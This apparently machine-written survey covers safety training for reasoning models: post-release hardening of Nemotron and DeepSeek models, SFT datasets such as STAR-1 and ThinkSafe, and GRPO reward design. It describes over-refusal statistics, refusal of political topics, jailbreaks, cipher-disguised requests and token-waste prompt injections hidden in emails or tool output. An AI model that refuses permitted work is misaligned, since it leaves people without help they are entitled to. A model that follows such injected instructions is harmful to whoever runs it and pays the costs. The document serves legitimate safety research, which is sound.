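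Ai2 also blends safety data into its other training instead of running a separate safety stage. Tülu 3's final stage was RL on tasks with checkable answers, which trained capability. Safety prompts made up about three times as large a share of the SFT mix for Tülu 3 as for Olmo 3 Think 32B, but this share is a poor predictor of how cautious either model will be, because the examples differ in quality and length and later stages can strengthen or weaken what they teach.

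JIUTIAN Research, the developer of JT-Safe-V2, began its safety work in pretraining. *JT-SAFE-V2* argues that safety methods applied after pretraining act like an external layer of control and leave the causes of unreliability in place. The developer therefore added notes to the start of its pretraining documents, giving details such as the date, the credibility of the source and safety attributes. The training loss excludes these notes, so the model can use them to predict the text but does not learn to write them. Much of this work addresses false or unsupported statements, which is a broader idea of safety than declining harmful requests. The developer still included safety in post-training.

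### A late pass on finished models

Scale AI's work is a clearer case of late safety training because NVIDIA had already finished and released the models. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), published on 1 December, covers Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (74 billion). Lightning had been available since 11 August, according to NVIDIA's model page, *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b* (2026).

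In the company's example, an analyst at a defence agency runs an open model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. With no outside filter, the model itself has to help with the first request and decline the second.

Scale AI picked four risks from a list that NVIDIA and Microsoft had published in October, choosing areas where open models scored badly or had no public test. They were adversarial misuse, profiling of people, excessive token generation and overreliance by users. The tests paired requests that the model should decline with similar ones that it should fulfil. The company reports these changes:

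| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking on | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| FORTRESS over-refusal score, thinking on | Lightning | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking off | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Profiling requests declined (%) | Bolt | 8 | 59 |
| Lawful versions of those requests completed (%) | Bolt | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Token-wasting instructions ignored (%) | Bolt | 47 | 93 |

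For misuse, the company began with SFT on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its red team, the staff who try to make models misbehave. To train the mode in which the model writes a reasoning trace, it added synthetic tasks and reasoning examples from open models, and then used DPO. SFT alone lowered the risk score by 5 points, to 20.8, without making Lightning refuse more often. The rest of the training lowered the score by another 5.5 points, but by the end Lightning refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts than it had originally. The defence analyst might accept those extra refusals in return for the lower risk, but a chemistry teacher might not.

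The training helped in both modes, but the trained model with thinking off still had a higher risk score than the untrained model with thinking on. Reasoning therefore seems to make Lightning safer. Zhu and colleagues saw the reverse in their 7-billion-parameter model, which complied far more often when it wrote a trace. A Lightning user who turns thinking off to save money loses more protection than the late safety training added.

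According to Scale AI's companion post, *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), Lightning gave fewer harmful responses on FORTRESS than comparable open models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash even before this training. The late safety training improved on earlier safety work, which may be easier than adding safety to a model that never had any. Scale AI wrote both the benchmark and the red-team training prompts, and it sells this kind of training, so a test by someone else would be stronger evidence. The company reports that Lightning's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond did not drop.

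Profiling required a finer distinction between harmful and ordinary requests. A company that asks a model to rank job candidates by interview score is asking for ordinary work, but if it also asks which candidates are probably foreign-born, the model has to guess at a personal trait and sort people by it. Scale AI wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task that left out the profiling. It also included legitimate tasks that resemble profiling, and files that differed only in a name, a stated trait or a school, to test whether those details changed the model's decision.

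Here the company used RL (group sequence policy optimisation) and trained with thinking off. The share of profiling requests that Bolt declined rose from 8 to 59 per cent, and it completed the lawful twins as reliably as before. It also declined 54 per cent of requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas left out of the training data, which suggests that it learned something general about profiling. But it still failed to decline about four requests in ten, which is a lot for an employer relying on the model to prevent discrimination.

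The side effects were small. Bolt refused slightly more harmless requests on one over-refusal benchmark and left slightly more questions unanswered on one bias benchmark, while its instruction following stayed the same within the margin of error. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186 in computing. Training Olmo 3 32B from the first token to a finished reasoning model took roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours, about 50,000 times as much. People also had to decide what counts as profiling and design the requests and their twins, which probably took most of the effort.

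In a token waste attack, an attacker hides decoy instructions in an email, a ticket or tool output so that the model generates a lot of useless text, which raises costs for whoever runs it. After the training, Bolt ignored nearly all such instructions with no loss in capability, and Scale AI says inference costs fell by more than 70 per cent. A company might therefore pay for this training even if it had no interest in safety.

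In the overreliance results, Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86 per cent of the time with thinking on and 37 per cent with it off. These figures compare two modes of the same model, so they do not show whether training reduced overreliance. The company says more training would aim to close the gap. Scale AI therefore has before-and-after results for only three of its four risks. Those results are split between two models, Lightning and Bolt, and neither is known to have all the improvements.

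### Other passes on released weights

R1's weak refusals and open weights made it an obvious candidate for late safety training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (March 2025), published two months after R1, describes safety training for the whole R1 family, from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to the full 671-billion-parameter model. The safety-trained version of the full model is called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise applied its SafeWork-R1 method to the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which had finished its reasoning training elsewhere.

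In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University launched a different model under the same name, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Baptista reports for Reuters that Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend AI chips to train it. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that the developers' post-training blocked nearly 100 per cent of threats of 14 common types, but had a success rate of only a little over 40 per cent against jailbreaks, in which users disguise their requests.

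Huawei's idea of safety also differs from Scale AI's. The threats Huawei lists include toxic speech and incitement to crime, which most developers would want a model to avoid, but also politically sensitive content. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, and Huawei advertised near-total success at preventing political discussion. A model that declines to discuss politics would count as over-refusing on many Western tests. Late training can instil either policy, so a "safety" score means little without knowing which requests the developer wanted the model to decline.

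NVIDIA publishes a safety recipe for companies that want to add safety training to open models themselves, partly because open-weight models don't always match a company's own safety policies. The recipe includes datasets, evaluation techniques and instructions for post-training, as well as separate software that filters requests and responses while the model runs.

The table compares these cases. The last column gives results reported by the developer or an outside tester. If neither reported any, it gives the amount of safety data the developer used.

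| Model | Where safety enters | Method | What was reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last 400 steps of the second RL round | RL with a safety reward model | FORTRESS risk 78.05, over-refusal 0.06 |
| SafeWork-R1 | After RL for general capability | RL on safety, values and capability together | Safety benchmarks up 46.54%, general ones up 13.45% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, joint RL and second distillation round | Blended data, plus a teacher for prompt injection | About 135,000 SFT examples; no safety benchmark in the main results |
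| Tülu 3 | SFT and preference optimisation | Blended data | About 12% of SFT prompts |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT | Blended data | 3.8% of SFT prompts |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, trained by Scale AI | After release | SFT, then DPO | FORTRESS risk 25.8 → 15.3, over-refusal 8.0 → 12.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, trained by Scale AI | After release | RL against profiling | Profiling requests declined 8% → 59% |
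| DeepSeek-R1-Safe, from Huawei and Zhejiang University | After release | Post-training | Nearly 100% on 14 threat types, over 40% against jailbreaks |

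## How does supervised safety fine-tuning work on a reasoning model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to add safety to a finished reasoning model. The training step is much the same in every method, but the methods differ in who writes the example responses and how much reasoning those responses contain. These choices affect how safe the model becomes and how well it keeps its other abilities.

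### The training step

Each example has a prompt x and a target response y, which consists of a trace followed by an answer. If the target has n tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n,

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the target. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. A token that already had a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, but one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Most of the pressure to change therefore comes from tokens the model would not have written, whether they express a refusal or just an unfamiliar style.

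The training loss excludes the prompt, so the model learns to respond to harmful requests, not to write them. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained this way on 1,000 examples. They updated the weights only 40 times, using batches of 128 and five passes over the data. This took 45 minutes on eight A5000 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, many trainers mix in harmless prompts with helpful responses. The loss becomes

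λ · L(harmful) + (1 − λ) · L(harmless),

where each L is an average over one kind of prompt and λ is the harmful share. In the SafeChain dataset, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, built for reasoning models, 22,112 of the 40,000 prompts are harmless. Half of those are worded like jailbreaks, so the model can't simply learn to refuse anything that looks like a trick.

STAR-1 contained only harmful requests, and models trained on it began to refuse harmless ones too. Wang, Tu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the requests into harmless ones with similar wording. For example, a question about breaking into a house became one about breaking into a locked spreadsheet. Adding 915 of these to the training data raised two models' average score for not refusing XSTest's harmless prompts from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent. It also lowered the share of safe responses to harmful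 prompts from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent, so choosing the proportion of harmless examples means balancing over-refusal against unsafe responses.

### Training on written rules

Several open datasets borrow from a method that OpenAI developed for its closed reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced training a model to reason about the text of safety rules. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call it the first method they know of to align reasoning models using curated reasoning traces.

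OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It put the relevant safety policy into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and had the model respond to prompts about risky subjects. A reward model with access to the policy scored the responses, and OpenAI kept the good ones. It then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on those prompts and responses. The reasoning in the responses still referred to the policy's rules, so the model had to learn the rules to reproduce that reasoning. OpenAI then trained the model with RL, using the same reward model.

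Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which responses to reward, and the model had to infer the rules from the rewards. In OpenAI's example of the new approach, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The o1 model decodes the request in its trace, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI used its internal policies and data, so researchers working on open models had to create their own.

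### Four kinds of target response

DirectRefusal, a dataset Huang and colleagues built for their safety tax experiments, contains almost no reasoning. They took harmful questions and refusals from the existing BeaverTails-refusal dataset and put the same reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", before every refusal. A model can learn this pattern quickly but gets no practice at telling a harmful request from a harmless one.

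SafeChain uses long traces from a larger model. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model generate five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if the safety grader Llama Guard classified all five as safe, then chose one of the five at random.

The larger model gave safe responses to only 55.3 per cent of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, so the method depends heavily on the filter. Requiring five safe responses also favours easy prompts. If the larger model responds safely to a prompt 90 per cent of the time, the prompt has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of passing. At 50 per cent, the chance is only 3 per cent. The dataset therefore contains few of the requests that the model was least likely to handle safely.

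STAR-1 adapts deliberative alignment and filters the data much more heavily. Wang, Tu and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, with an objective and rules for when to refuse, redirect or give limited help. GPT-4o sorted the requests into these categories. DeepSeek-R1 then responded to each request with the matching policy in its prompt. The researchers instructed the model to cite the relevant rules as if it remembered them, not as if the user had stated them.

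GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 responses, about 6 per cent, scored 10 on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing an example from the most over-represented combination of source and category.

ThinkSafe trains a model on its own responses rather than a larger model's. Lee and colleagues reused SafeChain's prompts and put an instruction before each harmful one: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model wrote a response, and they removed the instruction before training. For harmless prompts, the model responded as it normally would.

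The table shows invented targets for a mild request from a healthy user who wants a fake doctor's note to get Friday off work.

| Kind of target | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | I should not answer this question! | I can't help with that request. Is there something else you need? |
| SafeChain | Okay, so the user wants a doctor's note for Friday. Maybe they really are ill and can't get an appointment? No, they say they're fine. Their employer would take the note as real, and they could lose their job if anyone checked. Perhaps I could suggest asking for a day's leave. I should be polite about it… | I'm sorry, but I can't write a fake doctor's note. It could get you into serious trouble at work. You could ask your manager for a day's leave instead. |
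| STAR-1 | The user wants a forged medical note. The policy on illicit behaviour says I must refuse direct help with breaking the law. Using a forged note to claim sick pay is fraud, so that rule applies and I should decline. | I can't help with a forged medical note. Using one to claim sick pay could be fraud. |
| ThinkSafe | The user isn't ill and wants a note to show their boss. That would be lying to the employer. I'll say no and offer to help them ask for the day off. | I can't write that note, but I can help you ask for Friday off. |

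A real SafeChain trace would be several paragraphs longer. The ThinkSafe target would differ from model to model, because each model generates its own.

### How much the trace and the filter contribute

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested the value of the reasoning traces by deleting them from the STAR-1 examples and training on the answers alone. In three R1-Distill models, the share of safe responses was on average 18.5 points lower than with the traces. The gap was 36 points for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. But in ordinary instruct models, which don't normally write a trace, training on the answers alone raised safety by 14.3 points, compared with 10.7 when the traces were included. Training examples therefore seem to work best when they have the same form as the model's usual output.

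Lee and colleagues found much the same when they removed the traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept them in the harmless examples. Most models were less safe than with the full data, and reasoning got worse too. Qwen3-4B averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 77.2 when the refusals had traces. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupted the model's normal reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 model, however, was slightly safer without the traces.

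Training a reasoning model on answers alone can still make it very safe, but its programming ability may suffer. Jiang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B on SafeChain's prompts, replacing the long reasoning traces with short responses from GPT-3.5. The model gave safe responses to 95.2 per cent of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 53.4 per cent after training on SafeChain itself. But its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3 to 14.5 per cent, whereas training on SafeChain left it unchanged. The two datasets differ both in who wrote the responses and in whether they include traces, so either difference could explain the loss. The loss did not extend to HumanEval, another programming test, where both datasets raised the model's score.

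To test the filter, Wang, Tu and colleagues compared their 1,000 top-scoring examples with 1,000 from the same pool whose average score was 7.7. The top-scoring set made two models safer by an average of 11.9 points. It also beat 1,000 random SafeChain examples by 25.2 points, which the researchers credit to reasoning that cites specific policies. But more than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, so a random 1,000 would contain only about 450 harmful ones, which may explain some of the gap. Elaborate reasoning may not be essential either, since the survey by Wang and colleagues cites work in which simple reasoning traces gave comparable safety.

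### The argument for letting the model write its own targets

ThinkSafe's argument is based on the idea that safety training should change a model no more than necessary. For a given prompt, let p be the model's distribution over responses before safety training, and let a be the probability that the safety grader accepts a response drawn from p. Let p⁺ be the distribution over accepted responses alone, so that p⁺(y) = p(y)/a for each accepted response y.

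Now take any target distribution r that contains only accepted responses. It could come from the model itself, a larger model or a human writer. Lee and colleagues measure its distance from the original model by the KL divergence, which averages log [r(y) / p(y)] over responses drawn from r. All of these are accepted responses, so p(y) equals a · p⁺(y). Substituting this and separating the logarithm gives

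KL(r‖p) = −log(a) + KL(r‖p⁺).

The term −log(a) comes from ruling out the rejected responses, and it is the same for every target that passes the filter. The other term measures how differently r and the model distribute probability among the accepted responses, and it is zero only when r equals p⁺. The model's own accepted responses are therefore the closest to what it already does of all the targets that pass the filter.

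Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80 per cent of the time, so a = 0.2. It declines curtly 15 per cent of the time, and declines and suggests an alternative the other 5 per cent. Ruling out compliance produces a divergence of −log(0.2), or 1.61 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A teacher that usually suggests an alternative would increase the divergence further.

| Source of the target | Declines curtly (%) | Declines with an alternative (%) | KL from the original model (nats) |
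|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own accepted responses | 75 | 25 | 1.61 |
| The model when told to refuse | 90 | 10 | 1.68 |
| An external teacher | 25 | 75 | 2.16 |

The teacher's extra 0.55 nats come entirely from style, because both of its responses are safe. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and small differences in wording add up, so style could account for far more of the change than refusing does. On harmless prompts, almost all of the model's responses pass the filter. If the fraction that passes, a, is 0.99, the unavoidable change is only 0.01 nats, and nearly all of the change a teacher introduces is unnecessary.

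The most direct way to obtain p⁺ is to keep sampling until the grader accepts a response. That takes five attempts on average when a is 0.2, but 100 when it is 0.01. Telling the model that the request is harmful makes refusals much more common. With this instruction, Llama Guard 3 rejected only 4.84 per cent of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts and 0.16 per cent of Qwen3-8B's, so the larger model's responses needed almost no filtering.

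The instruction also distorts the target by changing which refusals the model writes. In the example, the model is curt more often when told to refuse, which adds 0.07 nats. Lee and colleagues call the average distortion H and show that it can't exceed the average of log(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction changes the odds of the accepted responses. If the instruction makes all of them more likely by the same factor, V is zero and the target is undistorted. In the example, V is 0.12, so the limit is 0.11 nats.

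A teacher has an extra cost of its own, G(harmless) on harmless prompts and G(harmful) on harmful ones. ThinkSafe's target is closer to the original model on average when

(1 − λ) · G(harmless) + λ · G(harmful) > λ · H.

Whether this holds depends on the model, the teacher and the instruction. Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence by measuring how predictable each dataset was to Qwen3-1.7B before training. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, was 1.55 on the ThinkSafe data and 7.35 on STAR-1. But perplexity also depends on how varied the text is, and the researchers sampled the ThinkSafe responses with settings that favour likely tokens, which would make them more predictable anyway.

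### What the argument leaves open

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence does not guarantee better reasoning. The calculation covers only the prompts in the safety data, so it does not measure any damage that changes to shared weights cause to the model's mathematical ability. The closest target also preserves the model's bad habits, so a model that reasons poorly about harm would be trained to imitate poor reasoning.

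The identity describes the target, which the trained model may not match. If the model is δ nats from a target made up only of accepted responses, the chance that it gives a response the filter would reject is at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 10 per cent when δ is 0.1. The same bound applies to training on a teacher's filtered responses, so it gives ThinkSafe no advantage. It is also only as reliable as the grader that does the filtering.

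Old behaviour often survives the training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six instruct models on filtered safety traces from seven reasoning models. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that drew an unsafe response, most of the eight were safe. On the unsafe responses, the trained model's token probabilities were closer to those of the original model. Choosing the response whose internal activations least resembled the original model's lowered the success rate of attacks by roughly 30 per cent.

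The experiments on ThinkSafe also leave out an important comparison. Lee and colleagues tried generating data without the instruction, but they used SafeChain's rule that all five responses must be safe. A prompt with a = 0.2 passes this rule only once in about 3,000 attempts, so the dataset consists mostly of prompts the model already handled well. Unsurprisingly, training on it did not make Qwen3-8B safer. A fairer test would have kept one accepted response for every prompt, which is the best target according to their theory. This might have been practical for many prompts, because Qwen3-8B already responded safely to most harmful test requests.

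The wording of the instruction also mattered. On Qwen3-0.6B, telling the model to refuse worked equally well before or after the request, but asking it to assess the risks or the user's intent first produced less safe models. With a blunt instruction, though, a trace could refer to being told that the prompt is harmful, which would make no sense once the instruction is removed. Such a trace could still pass a safety grader.

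### When an external teacher fits badly

A teacher model's size doesn't reliably predict how well its data will suit a student. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B write safety data for each other, using the same instruction. The R1 model became safer, but both models lost reasoning ability, and Qwen3's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. Qwen3 was the better reasoner before the exchange, so training on a weaker model's responses to harmless prompts may have hurt its reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B both lost reasoning ability in a similar exchange.

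Pathmanathan and Huang also found that neither a teacher's size nor its safety reliably predicted how safe the student would become. But small teachers damaged general ability more. Training on traces from R1-Distill-1.5B reduced Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's performance on general knowledge and school mathematics by 48 to 57 per cent. The students in this study were not reasoning models, so they had to learn to write traces while also learning safety. A finished reasoning model might lose less general ability.

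Training on a teacher's responses can even make a student less safe. In the ThinkSafe tests, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 4.5 per cent of StrongREJECT requests before any extra training and to 39 per cent after SFT on SafeChain. Every SafeChain response had passed a safety filter, but the teacher that wrote them was much less safe than Qwen3-8B. Learning to imitate it may have replaced better refusals that Qwen3-8B already gave.

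Safety data that closely matches a model's own writing can improve its safety less. SafeChain came from an R1-distilled model, and Huang and colleagues found that training another R1-distilled model on it lowered that model's GPQA score by only about one point. They suggested that familiar data does less damage. But SafeChain also improved that model's safety less than it improved s1.1-32B's, perhaps because familiar data gives a model less to learn.

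### What self-generated data cannot teach

ThinkSafe can only bring out refusals that the model can already write. Lee and colleagues expect it to struggle with a base model without any safety training. Such a model might need an external teacher or RL first. A developer with an unusual policy, such as a bank that forbids advice on particular products, would have to supply the rule, because the model couldn't infer it from being told to refuse. The developer could put the policy in the prompt while generating the data, as OpenAI did, and remove it before training.

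The dataset's labels, not the model, determine which prompts are treated as harmful and get the instruction. A harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful would teach the model to refuse harmless requests. The grader can also introduce errors by letting through a harmful response or discarding a good one. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard barely changed the results, but this is a weak test for the larger models because Llama Guard 3 had rejected few of their responses.

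ThinkSafe lowered R1-Distill-1.5B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT only from 82 to 74 per cent. Missing knowledge seems a plausible cause, since DeepSeek built the model from a mathematics model, but it produced acceptable responses to 87 per cent of the harmful prompts when told to refuse. It could therefore write the training targets, yet it learned little from them. STAR-1 did no better in the same tests, leaving the rate at 77 per cent, although Wang, Tu and colleagues had reported safe responses to 93 per cent of StrongREJECT after training the same model on the same data. They had trained all of the weights, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which may have changed this model too little for either dataset to work.

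ThinkSafe's data also consists of single requests, so the model gets no practice with users who reveal a harmful aim over several messages, or with harmful instructions that appear partway through an agentic task. The model writes all of its targets before training begins, so they become less typical of what it would write as its behaviour changes, and the advantage of training on its own words shrinks. Generating fresh data from the partly trained model could restore some of that advantage, but it would require more computing.

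## How is reinforcement learning used to add safety?

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new responses throughout training and a grader scores them. RL doesn't require anyone to write ideal responses, but someone has to decide what earns a high score, and the model will learn to produce whatever does.

### One update, worked through

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a grader gives each response i a reward rᵢ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the next step as

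Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. The result, Aᵢ, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read an ex-partner's email, and the model writes four responses. Their rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.316.

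| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests someone to talk to about the break-up | 0.9 | +1.26 |
| Declines in one sentence | 0.7 | +0.63 |
| Declines, but describes a phishing trick in the trace | 0.3 | −0.63 |
| Explains how to get into the account | 0.1 | −1.26 |

The one-sentence refusal gets a positive advantage only because two of the other responses scored lower. In a group with three responses that scored 0.9, training would make the same refusal less likely.

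Training then adjusts the probability of every token in the four responses. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in the best response once it is 20 per cent more likely, or from a token in the worst response once it is 20 per cent less likely. This keeps one batch from changing the model too much. Over the whole run, the KL penalty limits the model's drift from its starting point. The model then writes responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

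### When every response scores the same

If all four responses had explained how to get into the account and scored 0.1, each score would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The same would happen if all four responses were perfect refusals.

If the grader only labels responses safe or unsafe, a group is useful only when it contains both. For a model that responds safely with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of G responses is

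1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The model learns from a group of responses to a request only if some are safe and others unsafe. If each response has probability p of being safe, the chance that a group of eight is mixed is 99 per cent when p is 0.5, 34 per cent when p is 0.05, and only 8 per cent when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the requests it is least likely to answer safely. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and R1-Distill models this way, about half of the groups contained only unsafe responses.

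Finer scores only partly solve the problem. If four harmful responses score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of +1.34, slightly more than the good refusal's advantage in the table. Training would encourage a harmful response for being marginally less bad than the others.

Some RL recipes also give a bonus for varied output, which can make training on a group of responses that are all unsafe counterproductive. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so only the bonus and the KL penalty affect the model. Chen and colleagues show that together they flatten the distribution over the responses the model can already produce. If the two have equal weight, a model that gave one harmful plan 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent would move towards 67 and 33 per cent, complying as often as before but in more varied ways.

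One remedy is to add an SFT term that raises the likelihood of a prewritten safe response to each harmful prompt, so that the model can still learn when every response in a group is unsafe. When Chen and colleagues added this term to a version of GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24.3 to 49.7 per cent. The prewritten responses came from ThinkSafe, so the method combines RL with the kind of self-generated data described in the previous section.

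*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a brief SFT warm-up before RL. The warm-up fine-tunes the model on responses to 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1. Each response includes a trace that assesses the request, identifies the harm and justifies refusing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward after 20 RL steps was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it. By step 100 the gap had narrowed, with rewards of 0.89 and 0.72. The warm-up gives RL a better start, but these are training rewards rather than safety test results, so it may not make the final model safer.

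Sun and colleagues also select prompts of moderate difficulty for each model, discarding the easiest tenth and favouring those near the average difficulty of the rest. Training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge.

### What to reward

The obvious way to reward safety is to give the model one point each time it refuses. The table shows the average reward three hypothetical models would earn under different reward rules if half of all requests were harmful.

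| Rule | Refuses everything | Helps with everything | Tells the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward refusal on every prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward refusal, train on harmful prompts only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward refusal of harmful prompts and help with harmless ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the first rule, refusing everything is the best strategy. The second rule is less obviously flawed, but it does not reward the model for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model can easily start refusing both.

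In SAVeR², safety RL without rewards for helping with harmless prompts raised the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's refusals of such prompts from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent across three over-refusal tests. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and rewarded the model for recognising that they were harmless, acting consistently with that judgement, and giving a useful answer. This reduced refusals to 22.3 per cent, still almost five times the original rate, while safety on two harmful test sets fell from 99.0 to 96.1 per cent. Scale AI used lawful twins for the same purpose in its RL against profiling.

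The reward for harmless prompts also needs care, because a safety grader may give a needless refusal full marks. Chen and colleagues score responses to these prompts for safety, usefulness and honesty, then use the lower of the safety score and the average of all three as the reward. A needless refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 therefore gets 0.6, while a helpful answer with 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. They also apply an extra KL penalty only on harmless prompts, so that it doesn't limit changes in how the model handles harmful ones. Their version of Qwen3-8B refused 14.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts without either measure and 1.2 per cent with both.

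### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

A model can work out a harmful plan in its trace and still earn full marks for refusing in its answer. SAVeR² therefore uses four rewards for harmful prompts. The trace should explicitly assess the risk, both trace and answer should be free of harmful content, the two should agree, and the refusal should come with useful advice. GPT-4o scores each one using notes that another model wrote for that prompt, such as a list of its risks. These notes cut the average difference between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.16 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

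The table compares this approach with GRPO using a single safety reward, both applied to the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The BSA benchmark scores the answer and the reasoning about risk separately. The last column gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training | StrongREJECT (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | BSA answers (%) | BSA traces (%) | General ability (%) |
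|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 53.2 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 65.5 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 77.9 | 64.8 |

The single reward made nearly all the answers safe but hardly improved the reasoning behind them. The separate rewards improved both, although BSA measures largely what those rewards encourage, an explicit and accurate account of the risk. Removing the reward for harmless content did the most damage, lowering the WildJailbreak score to 66.4 per cent.

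These headline safety scores match those of the version trained without rewards for helping with harmless prompts, which refused nearly half of the prompts in the over-refusal tests. The version trained with those rewards has slightly lower safety scores, but they are more relevant to anyone choosing a model for ordinary users.

Sun and colleagues also tried a much weaker grader, Qwen2.5-7B. It responded safely to 72.5 per cent of the harmful requests in two tests, while the model trained on its scores responded safely to 97.5 per cent. It seems to be easier for a model to recognise a bad response, when given notes on what to look for, than to avoid producing one.

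The method also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. It raised the BSA trace score from 38.0 to 73.0 per cent and the answer score from 94.6 to 98.8 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent.

### Does RL protect reasoning better than SFT?

In *Beyond SFT*, published in December 2025, Jinghan Jia, Nathalie Baracaldo and Sijia Liu argue that reinforcement learning adds safety. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, which combines the usual transformer design with another called Mamba. They measured safety with AIR-Bench, where GPT-4o judged how often each model refused, and AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the AttaQ answers from 0 to 1.

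SFT on STAR-1 raised the R1-Distill model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but Granite's by only 0.02. Granite was safer to begin with and had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the R1-Distill model ended up with a higher score. The researchers suspect that the dataset suited the R1-Distill model better because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its responses. A test of how well each model predicted the text supported this.

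The results also depended heavily on the dataset. SafeChain did not improve the R1-Distill model's AttaQ score and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49. Another set of safety traces, R2D-R1, made both models somewhat safer but reduced Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 74.2 to 60.1 per cent.

For RL, the researchers used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, with the STAR-1 prompts. A general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trace and answer together. The table compares the results with those of SFT on STAR-1, the best of the three SFT datasets overall.

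| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
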